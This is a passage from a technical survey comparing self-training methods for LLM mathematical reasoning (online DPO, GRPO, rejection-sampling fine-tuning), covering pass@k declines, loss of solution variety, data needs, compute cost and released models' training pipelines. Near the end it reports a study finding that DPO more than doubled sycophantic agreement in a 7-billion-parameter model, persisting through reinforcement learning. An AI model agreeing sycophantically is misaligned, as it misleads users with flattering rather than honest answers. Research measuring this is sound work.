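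Training on fresh samples could also make solutions too short. Early in training, the Llama model's shorter solutions were more often correct than its longer ones, so the preference pairs favoured short solutions. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference model, online DPO shortened solutions until their length collapsed and the reward fell. Replacing the reference model along with the sampling model prevented the collapse by loosening the constraint to stay close to the original model, while a higher learning rate made collapse more likely.

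DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. This happened less often with a larger epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus epsilon. For a steady gradient of one millionth, the parameter moves by 99% of the learning rate when epsilon is $10^{-8}$, but by only about 1% when epsilon is $10^{-4}$, the value used for mathematics. Tiny, mostly noisy gradients therefore have much less influence with the larger value.

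Entropy fell sharply in every mathematics run that used fresh samples, whether with DPO or GRPO. Adding entropy bonuses of several strengths to the loss did not reliably stabilise entropy. The offline run showed no fall, but its samples all came from the original model, so the measurement could not have detected one.

### Older samples in group methods

Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples because they considered its use on older ones theoretically unclear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by deriving group-relative REINFORCE without assuming that the samples come from the current policy. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and the group-relative version subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, as GRPO does.

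One way to do so starts from the same objective as DPO, with the policy at the start of the update, $\pi_t$, as the reference and $\tau$ as the penalty weight. Define for each solution

$$a_i = r_i - \tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i\mid x)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. For the best policy, $a_i$ is the same for every solution, because the formula for that policy makes each one equal to $\tau\log Z(x)$. Training can therefore minimise the spread of the $a_i$ within a group. Before the policy has moved, $a_i$ equals $r_i$, and the direction that reduces the spread fastest is

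$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. This is the GRPO update without its divisions, clipping and KL term, and the argument holds whichever model wrote the solutions. With one correct and one wrong solution, the loss is the same as IPO's apart from a constant factor, with a target gap of $1/\tau$.

The argument doesn't imply that old samples are as good as new ones. After the first step, the logarithm in $a_i$ starts to restrain the policy, but plain REINFORCE leaves it out. The loss also compares only solutions in the group, so it doesn't directly limit other solutions that the policy has started to favour. This fits the two principles that Yao and colleagues draw from their analysis, regularising the updates and actively shaping the training data. They show that two existing algorithms, Online Policy Mirror Descent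 and Asymmetric REINFORCE, are regularised forms of the same loss.

### Diminishing gains over repeated rounds

Pang and colleagues' fourth round of DPO added only half a point on GSM8K, and other methods also level off. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, GSM8K, MATH and short programming tasks. They fine-tuned each model on human solutions, then ran repeated rounds of fine-tuning on correct samples, DPO, or the two in alternation. Each of these rounds started from the latest model and trained it only on model-written solutions, with 50 sampled per problem.

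Accuracy usually levelled off or fell after four or five rounds. Mistral-7B scored 61.8% on GSM8K after the first fine-tuning, and peaked at 68.9% with repeated fine-tuning, 71.0% with DPO and 72.8% with alternating the two.

Wu and colleagues suggest choosing a method by the share of the model's samples that are correct after the first fine-tuning. DPO or alternation was best when the share was above half, and repeated fine-tuning was usually best below that. The rule fits 11 of their 12 combinations of model and task, but the measure is doubtful, because Llama-2-7B's share was 54% on the programming tasks, where its most likely answer was right only 19% of the time.

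Mistral-7B apparently learned to solve some test problems, which a later model answered correctly and the first fine-tuned model did not when each gave its most likely answer. However, the first model solved nearly all of these problems when given up to 64 samples per problem. Most of the gain came from more frequently producing solutions that the first model could already find.

Over the same rounds, the models' solutions became more alike in wording and meaning, and their mathematical solutions used fewer distinct equations. This was true of both correct and wrong solutions. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than repeated fine-tuning did.

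Sampling settings could explain part of the loss of variety. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which makes likely tokens more likely. If two correct first steps have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and fine-tuning reproduces the sampled frequencies exactly, the probabilities would be 0.78 and 0.22 after four rounds, even though the verifier's checks did not favour either step.

After training on GSM8K, accuracy on harder algebra problems from MATH fell with repeated fine-tuning and with alternation, but rose with DPO. DPO also widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which Wu and colleagues interpret as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. They calculate the gap as the difference in accuracy divided by accuracy on the easiest level, so it can widen when accuracy improves on easy problems and stays the same on hard ones.

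### Higher accuracy with fewer solvable problems

Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
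| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss at 256 attempts came after step 150. From then on, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems, a sign of overfitting. A larger set of training problems might therefore have delayed the loss.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can diverge because pass@256 is very sensitive to changes in small pass rates. If a problem's pass rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001, pass@1 drops by less than one percentage point, but the chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. On another benchmark, training increased both the number of problems with pass rates near 1 and the number that the model never solved.

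Lower entropy explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's. Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the original, but adding one with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

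### Can training add new abilities?

Wen and colleagues' CoT-pass@k results suggest that some of the original model's successes at large $k$ are right answers with faulty reasoning. Another reply is that training stopped too early. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 method, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

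Their method adds help from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 solutions per problem to measure difficulty. They then chose ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, and fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to those. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary GRPO lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with ordinary GRPO and rose to 88.0% with the new method.

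These results don't refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add abilities. Cai and colleagues don't compare their method with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions alone, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributes. Some starting scores are also implausibly low. An 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning starts at 15.2% on MATH-500, whereas an older, smaller model of the same kind started at 71.6% in Yu and colleagues' experiments. If the test settings cut off long solutions, part of the gain could come from the model learning to finish before the cutoff.

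Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment remains cleaner evidence of new abilities, because it used no teacher.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards reduce variety

Dymetman (2026) explains the loss of variety mathematically in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. If correct solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every policy that is always correct has the maximum average reward. A policy that always writes the same correct solution to a problem scores as well as one that uses every correct method, so the reward does not favour variety.

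Among policies that are always correct, a KL penalty favours the one with the smallest divergence from the original model. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches this one, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. It is the original model restricted to correct solutions and rescaled, and its divergence is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the pass rate. For the pencil problem, with a pass rate of 0.25, that is 1.4, compared with 6.3 for always writing the single correct solution whose original probability was 0.0018.

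In practice a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, because doing so means coordinating choices across the whole text. Learning to repeat one correct solution is much easier. Training then chooses among imperfect policies by

$$\text{probability of being correct} - \beta \times \text{divergence from the original}$$

Suppose a varied policy is correct 95% of the time with a divergence of 1.3 from the reference model, and a narrow one is correct 99% of the time with a divergence of 6.3. Score each policy by its accuracy minus $\beta$ times its divergence. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in the original GRPO experiment, the varied policy scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.74. With $\beta = 0.001$, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for GRPO, the narrow policy scores higher, at 0.98 against 0.95. The two scores are equal at $\beta = 0.008$. Replacing the reference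 model every round has a similar effect to reducing $\beta$, so it also favours narrow policies.

Dymetman demonstrated the collapse on three-symbol sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy could see only the previous symbol, so it couldn't represent all nine correct sequences in the right proportions. It put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at $\beta = 0.2$, and 97% on 000 alone at $\beta = 0.1$. A policy without this restriction also collapsed at small $\beta$ when trained directly from the original model, though starting from a solution found with a larger $\beta$ reduced the problem.

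The theory deals with loss of variety among solutions to a single problem, which can't by itself explain a fall in pass@k. A model that always writes the same correct solution to a problem has a pass@k of 1 on it. Pass@k falls only if approaches that work on most problems replace rarer ones that other problems need. This is plausible because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, but neither the theory nor the toy experiment tests it.

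One possible remedy is to reverse the divergence and minimise $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $p_*$ is the filtered model. This penalises a policy for leaving out any correct solution the original model would write. The first round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this, provided the program samples at a temperature of 1 and keeps every correct solution. Dymetman cites experiments in which divergences closer to this one preserved more variety. But reversing the divergence can sacrifice accuracy when the model is too limited. In the toy example, the policy with the smallest reversed divergence was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% before training.

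### Training mainly on wrong solutions

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the reinforcement-learning update separately. They trained one version of each model only to raise the probability of its correct solutions, and another only to lower the probability of its wrong ones. Both versions used fresh samples, with eight solutions for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems.

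For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct solutions alone improved pass@1 but lowered pass@$k$ below the original model's for $k$ above 8. Training on wrong solutions alone improved pass@1 nearly as much as GRPO did, kept entropy close to its starting level, and achieved a higher pass@256 than GRPO. The table gives MATH results for Qwen3-4B, trained in its faster mode, which omits the long reasoning written in its "thinking" mode.

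| Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode, before training | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| Faster mode, GRPO | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| Faster mode, wrong solutions only | 94.0% | 98.0% |

Training on correct solutions alone did not improve this model's faster mode.

This happens because training shifts probability among the possible next tokens. Suppose that after "14 × 12 = 168" the model could correctly continue with either "23 × 5" or "5 × 23", or mistakenly with "168 − 23". Rewarding a solution that continues with "23 × 5" takes probability from both alternatives, including the correct one. Penalising "168 − 23" moves its probability to the two correct continuations, with more going to whichever was already more likely.

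This works only if those preferences are good, and Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining existing knowledge rather than introducing new behaviour. The Qwen3 result fits that description, since training brought out an ability the model already showed in its other mode. Fresh samples probably matter too, because they keep the penalty on mistakes the model still makes, unlike the fixed set in Oh and colleagues' long run. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping both halves of the update but giving the wrong solutions more weight, which improved overall pass@k on MATH, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

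### Training for success in several attempts

Another approach is to maximise pass@K directly for a chosen number of attempts, $K$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, start from its gradient:

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^K\right] = K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\nabla p$$

The direction is the same as for ordinary training, but the weight includes the probability that the other $K-1$ attempts all fail. With $K=8$, the weight is 3.8 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.06 at 0.5, so training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

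In practice, the program estimates that probability from the other samples in the group. With eight solutions to the pencil problem and $K=4$, it calculates the chance that three drawn at random from the other seven are all wrong. This is 20/35, or 0.57, for a correct solution and 10/35, or 0.29, for a wrong one. The program multiplies each solution's usual weight by this number. If six of the eight were correct, no three of the others could all be wrong, and the problem would drop out of training.

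Simpler rules have related effects. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's weights by $1-p$ is equivalent to maximising

$$\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The first term is GRPO's usual function, up to a constant. The second term is largest at a pass rate of 0.5, so it reduces the incentive to make the model certain on problems it already solves.

For a single problem, pass@K rises whenever $p$ does, so these objectives don't reward using several correct methods. They protect pass@k by giving easy problems less weight in training. They also can't help when every sample fails. The best evidence that such weighting improves results with many attempts comes from MaxRL.

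### Mixing in earlier data

Continuing from the latest model can also erase abilities that the new data do not cover. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their mathematics-trained model further on chatbot requests, its Math500 score fell from 58.7% to 33.3%, below the original model's 47.4%. Training on both kinds of data together from the start gave 57.3%, and chatbot scores were slightly better than with chatbot requests alone.

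Mixing therefore protected a skill that sequential training destroyed. It is less certain whether mixing also protects variety within mathematics. Pang and colleagues' gains levelled off even though every round included human solutions, but they did not run a comparison without those solutions.

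## Measured comparisons, data needs and cost

A fair comparison gives every method the same starting model, training problems, number of samples and tuning effort. It must also state what counts as an equal amount of training, because that choice can change which method performs better. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the outcome, with a version that uses Monte Carlo estimates to reward intermediate steps. The version with step rewards is ahead after the same number of updates, but ends 14.3 points behind with the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time.

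Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. In the same paper, choosing problems with a predicted pass rate near one half raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy by 1.7 points, but ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of that.

Estimates of GPU time also depend on what they include. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), a comparison of PPO and GRPO, counts the time spent generating solutions, training the policy, training PPO's value network and copying new weights to the machines that generate solutions. It leaves out evaluation, idle time and the initial training of the value network.

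### Six methods on the same mathematics problems

Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base and five of them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. RAFT trains the model to imitate only correct solutions. RAFT++ adds the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses for samples from a slightly older version of the model. Reinforce is a plain policy-gradient method with rewards of 1 and −1 and no group average. RAFT and GRPO both used four solutions per problem. The scores are percentages, averaged over 16 attempts at each test problem.

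| Method | Average, Qwen | Average, Llama | Math500, Qwen | Minerva Math, Qwen | OlympiadBench, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 14.0 | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 26.3 | 77.4 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 27.5 | 80.5 | 35.8 | 41.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | – | 75.7 | 30.5 | 38.3 |
| Reinforce | 52.9 | 23.4 | 80.6 | 36.1 | 42.1 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 27.0 | 79.6 | 34.8 | 41.1 |
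| GRPO | 53.9 | 29.4 | 81.6 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

GRPO beats RAFT by 4 points on Qwen. RAFT++, which adds probability ratios and clipping to RAFT, closes 2.6 points of that gap while still training only on correct solutions, so most of the gap on Qwen came from how RAFT handled old samples. On Llama, RAFT++ closes 1.2 points of a 3.1-point gap. Clipping was essential, since adding probability ratios without it gave worse results than plain RAFT.

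RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to RAFT++'s entropy, which had fallen much faster than GRPO's. They tested this on Llama by raising the upper clipping limit, as *DAPO* does. Entropy stayed higher and the later stages of training improved. This supports their explanation, but the higher limit also allows larger updates, which could also have caused the improvement.

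Reinforce did worse than plain RAFT on Llama, and Xiong and colleagues trace this to problems on which all four sampled solutions were wrong. Reinforce lowers the probability of all four, while GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Removing these problems from Reinforce produced the largest rise in training reward. Removing problems with only correct solutions did little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little more. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds of problem, performed about as well as GRPO and stayed closer to the starting model.

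The harm probably comes from noise. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, but four samples are too few to average out the noise this adds. At a pass rate of 0.14, the Llama model's starting average, all four sampled solutions to a problem are wrong 55% of the time.

One ablation fits poorly with the conclusion that GRPO's main benefit comes from skipping problems where every sampled answer is wrong. Subtracting each group's average reward also gives these all-wrong groups an advantage of zero, yet it didn't raise the training reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. Skipping these problems is therefore unlikely to explain all of GRPO's benefit.

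### When imitation falls further behind

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap between imitation and GRPO on program-generated puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then compute a count, sum or similar result. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 67.3% before training. Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune rejection-sampling fine-tuning but only a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline can't explain the gap.

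| Training problems | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 problems of varied difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 of those with both correct and wrong samples | 66.9% | 77.8% |

For the two sets of 100 problems, each method used 19,200 samples. Fine-tuning drew all its samples from the original model, while GRPO drew new ones at each of 300 steps. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds on the 73 problems, with new samples each round, raised its score from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

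Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, which were scarce in the fine-tuning data. In the varied set, hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training solutions, because Chaudhry did not cap the number of solutions per problem. Capping it might have narrowed the gap between GRPO and fine-tuning.

Xiong and colleagues' version of imitation drew new samples at every iteration from a pool of about 860,000 problems. The two studies are therefore compatible if imitation needs fresh samples and many problems to perform about as well as GRPO, but neither study tested this directly.

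GRPO made the model more reliable on the puzzles without increasing the number it could solve. The original model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### Why DPO ranks differently across studies

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, concluded that DPO could match reinforcement learning at much lower cost. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six rounds of DPO on 8,000 MATH problems, pairing correct with wrong solutions. The sampling temperature was 0.7 for the first three rounds. Gains had nearly stopped by then, so they raised it to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last.

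The table compares the DPO-VP model with models that other groups trained from the same starting point. The last score column averages only MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, the benchmarks that Xiong and colleagues used.

| Model | Method and training problems | Average, five benchmarks | Average, three benchmarks | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 32.0% | 35.3% | – |
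| DPO-VP | DPO, 8,000 | 48.2% | 49.0% | 4 A800 GPUs, under a day |
| DPO-R1-Zero | DPO, 200,000 | 47.0% | 48.5% | Not given |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Reinforcement learning, 8,000 | 48.8% | 49.4% | 32 H100 GPUs, 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning, 8,000 | 47.7% | 52.8% | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 day |

The five-benchmark averages are nearly equal, but they include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. One more correct AIME answer raises the average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO-VP and SimpleRL-Zero. Xiong and colleagues left AIME out because it was too noisy. On the three larger benchmarks, DPO-VP trails PURE-VR by almost 4 points.

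DPO scores about the same in the two studies, at 49.0% and 48.2%. Its rank changes mainly because the reinforcement-learning models score higher in Xiong and colleagues' comparison, where PPO reached 51.8% and GRPO 53.9%. But their DPO run came from a different codebase, so comparisons with it are less controlled than the others in their table. Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO and GRPO on a Llama model under more closely matched conditions and found no measurable difference.

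DPO's advantage in compute is clearer. Tu and colleagues ran six rounds on four GPUs, each with up to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training. That is at most 84 GPU-hours, compared with about 190 for PURE-VR and about 1,150 for SimpleRL-Zero. The groups used different chips and may not have tried to minimise compute, so the differences don't reflect the efficiency of the algorithms alone. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that DPO explores too little to keep improving over long training.

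### Qwen models and mathematics training

Many of these experiments use Qwen models, which respond unusually well to mathematics training. Tu and colleagues found that one round of DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 56.7% to as much as 64.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose only from 25.4% to 26.5%, even though it had first received supervised fine-tuning. A complete lack of correct samples can't explain the small gain, because the Llama model solved 82% of GSM8K test problems at least once in eight attempts. Xiong and colleagues' smaller Llama model doubled its score with GRPO, so Llama models can improve with longer training on fresh samples.

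Some of Qwen's apparent improvement comes from how researchers test it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on Math500 in Xiong and colleagues' tests and 64.8% in Tu and colleagues'. Training can make up a difference of that size by teaching the model to answer in the expected format. Tu and colleagues also found that, before any DPO, the model often wrote Python code it couldn't run and phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate". Training strengthened this rechecking rather than introducing it.

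Another possible cause is that the model saw test problems during its original training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) warn that outsiders can't rule this out for open-weight models such as Qwen, because their developers don't publish the training data. They note that such contamination can make random rewards work as well as correct ones.

A program generated Chaudhry's puzzles for the study, so they should largely avoid this problem. When Qwen3-4B-Base always chose its most likely token, training with random rewards lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7%, and rewarding any answer in the right format lowered it to 63.7%. The format reward raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%. Each control was run only once, but the results suggest that correct rewards are necessary for real improvement on new problems, and that better formatting can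 look like better reasoning.

### Larger comparisons from 2026

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's reference solutions, so it wasn't self-training.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
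| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO variant | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO goes from worst to best as the model grows, which Li presents as evidence that rankings from small models don't carry over to larger ones. Formatting accounts for part of this change. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted answers in any format, so its 10.7% score is mostly a formatting failure. SimPO's low scores may also reflect Li's choice of $\beta = 0.1$, which is common for DPO but much smaller than SimPO normally needs, because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens.

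The methods differed by 19 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters but by only half a point on MATH. Training on grade-school problems apparently improved performance on those problems without improving mathematical reasoning more generally.

Li also compared DPO with 19 variants and found none significantly better after correcting for the number of tests, but the results are too noisy to rule out useful gains. ORPO and DPO-Positive each averaged about 4 points more than DPO. With five runs per variant and a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, the standard error of a difference is about 1.4 points.

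The GRPO variant took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters. At 0.5 billion parameters, it cost 46 times as much as the best offline methods and performed slightly worse.

None of these studies compares all the families on a model larger than 7 billion parameters. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares DPO with supervised fine-tuning at up to 27 billion, on formal logic problems whose solutions a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 of the same problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by DPO and 8 only by fine-tuning. At 27 billion, DPO raised the rate of verified correct solutions by 4.6 percentage points. DPO mainly helped the models solve the same problems more reliably.

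### What each method requires

| Requirement | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | DPO on whole solutions | Step-level DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct or wrong for each solution | Correct or wrong for each solution | Also the position of a bad step | Correct or wrong for each solution |
| Samples per problem | 1 to 192 | Usually 8 to 50 | Whole solutions plus continuations, often 4 to 8 per step | 2 to 64, often 8 or 16 |
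| Usable problems | At least one correct sample | Both correct and wrong samples | A wrong solution and a better continuation | Both correct and wrong samples |
| Extra models in memory during training | None | Reference model | Reference model | None without a KL penalty, otherwise a reference model |
| Tolerance of stale samples | Works for a whole round, but fresh samples help | Works offline, with lower accuracy | Works offline, but mistakes go out of date | Low without corrections, so training usually refreshes samples often |
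| Size of published training sets | 47,000 solutions for RFT | 55,000 to 200,000 pairs | About 10,000 pairs for Step-DPO | 8,000 to 860,000 problems |

Using rollouts to find bad steps in solutions can take more compute than sampling the solutions. DPO can save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training. PPO's value network adds overhead that depends on the network's design, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026).

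The proportion of usable problems, meaning those with both correct and wrong sampled solutions, depends on the number of samples and changes during training. In Chaudhry's varied set, 73 of 100 problems had both among eight samples, and 95 had at least one correct solution among 192. During GRPO on that set, the share of groups whose solutions were all correct or all wrong rose from under 30% to more than 60%. *DAPO* replaces such groups with new samples. Yue and colleagues found that this required about three to six times as many samples per batch as other algorithms.

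A stronger model supplies more usable data from the same number of samples. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about weather data. In that work, 55.0% of the 27-billion-parameter model's solutions earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 31.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The method keeps at most two solutions per question, preferring those with fewer errors and shorter responses.

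Generating long solutions takes more computation than training on them. Lambert reports in *Lecture 5* that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used 5 to 14 times as much computation for generation as for training, and that the training GPUs were idle about 75% of the time. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* gives the computation needed for generation as a reason for choosing Step-DPO over GRPO for long solutions. Offline DPO also needs generated pairs, but it can generate them before training and reuse them across several runs.

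### Training pipelines of released models

Llama 3's post-training in 2024 consisted of six rounds of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from later that year, instead uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same order, with reinforcement learning starting from the best DPO checkpoints.

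Lambert outlines DeepSeek-R1's main stages as initial supervised fine-tuning, large-scale reinforcement learning and distillation into smaller models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the initial fine-tuning. Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning began to work well for reasoning partly because the models available from about 2024 were good enough to start from.

Olmo 3 Think kept a DPO stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues had found that more fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, so they paired those solutions with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B to create a contrast in quality. A similar contrast also helped in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The 200,000 pairs came from other models, so this stage wasn't self-training. The reinforcement learning stage used a modified GRPO on about 100,000 prompts.

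| Benchmark, 7-billion-parameter model | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4% | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% |

DPO accounts for almost all the improvement in programming, and reinforcement learning for all the improvement in following instructions. The stages ran in sequence, so these scores don't show how well reinforcement learning would have done without DPO.

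DPO also used much less compute. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a full search over learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours, excluding the compute for generating the preference pairs. The extended reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 Think took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, and performance was still improving when it stopped.

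Preference pairs can also teach unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning.

Developers in 2026 disagree about whether DPO is worth including. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing Olmo 3's preference pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Plain DPO lowered accuracy, so the developers disabled two mechanisms that balance work between the sub-networks, because the mechanisms' settings suited the higher learning rates of earlier stages. DPO then improved response quality while preserving reasoning.

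*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from supervised fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. Programs could check the solution to every training problem, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors could have dominated the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning even for open-ended replies, which programs can't check in this way. Its developers preferred reinforcement learning to DPO because a reward model could score the policy's current outputs instead of a fixed set of pairs.

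*Limite 1B* (2026), from November, combines nearly all the approaches. The developers first trained a small model on a teacher's outputs, then ran one pass of DPO with log-probabilities averaged over length. After that, they alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, because continued reinforcement learning became unstable with their high learning rate and stale samples. They used the fine-tuning to add specific information and raise pass@k, but warn that it can move the model away from the text it would normally write and make its samples less coherent.
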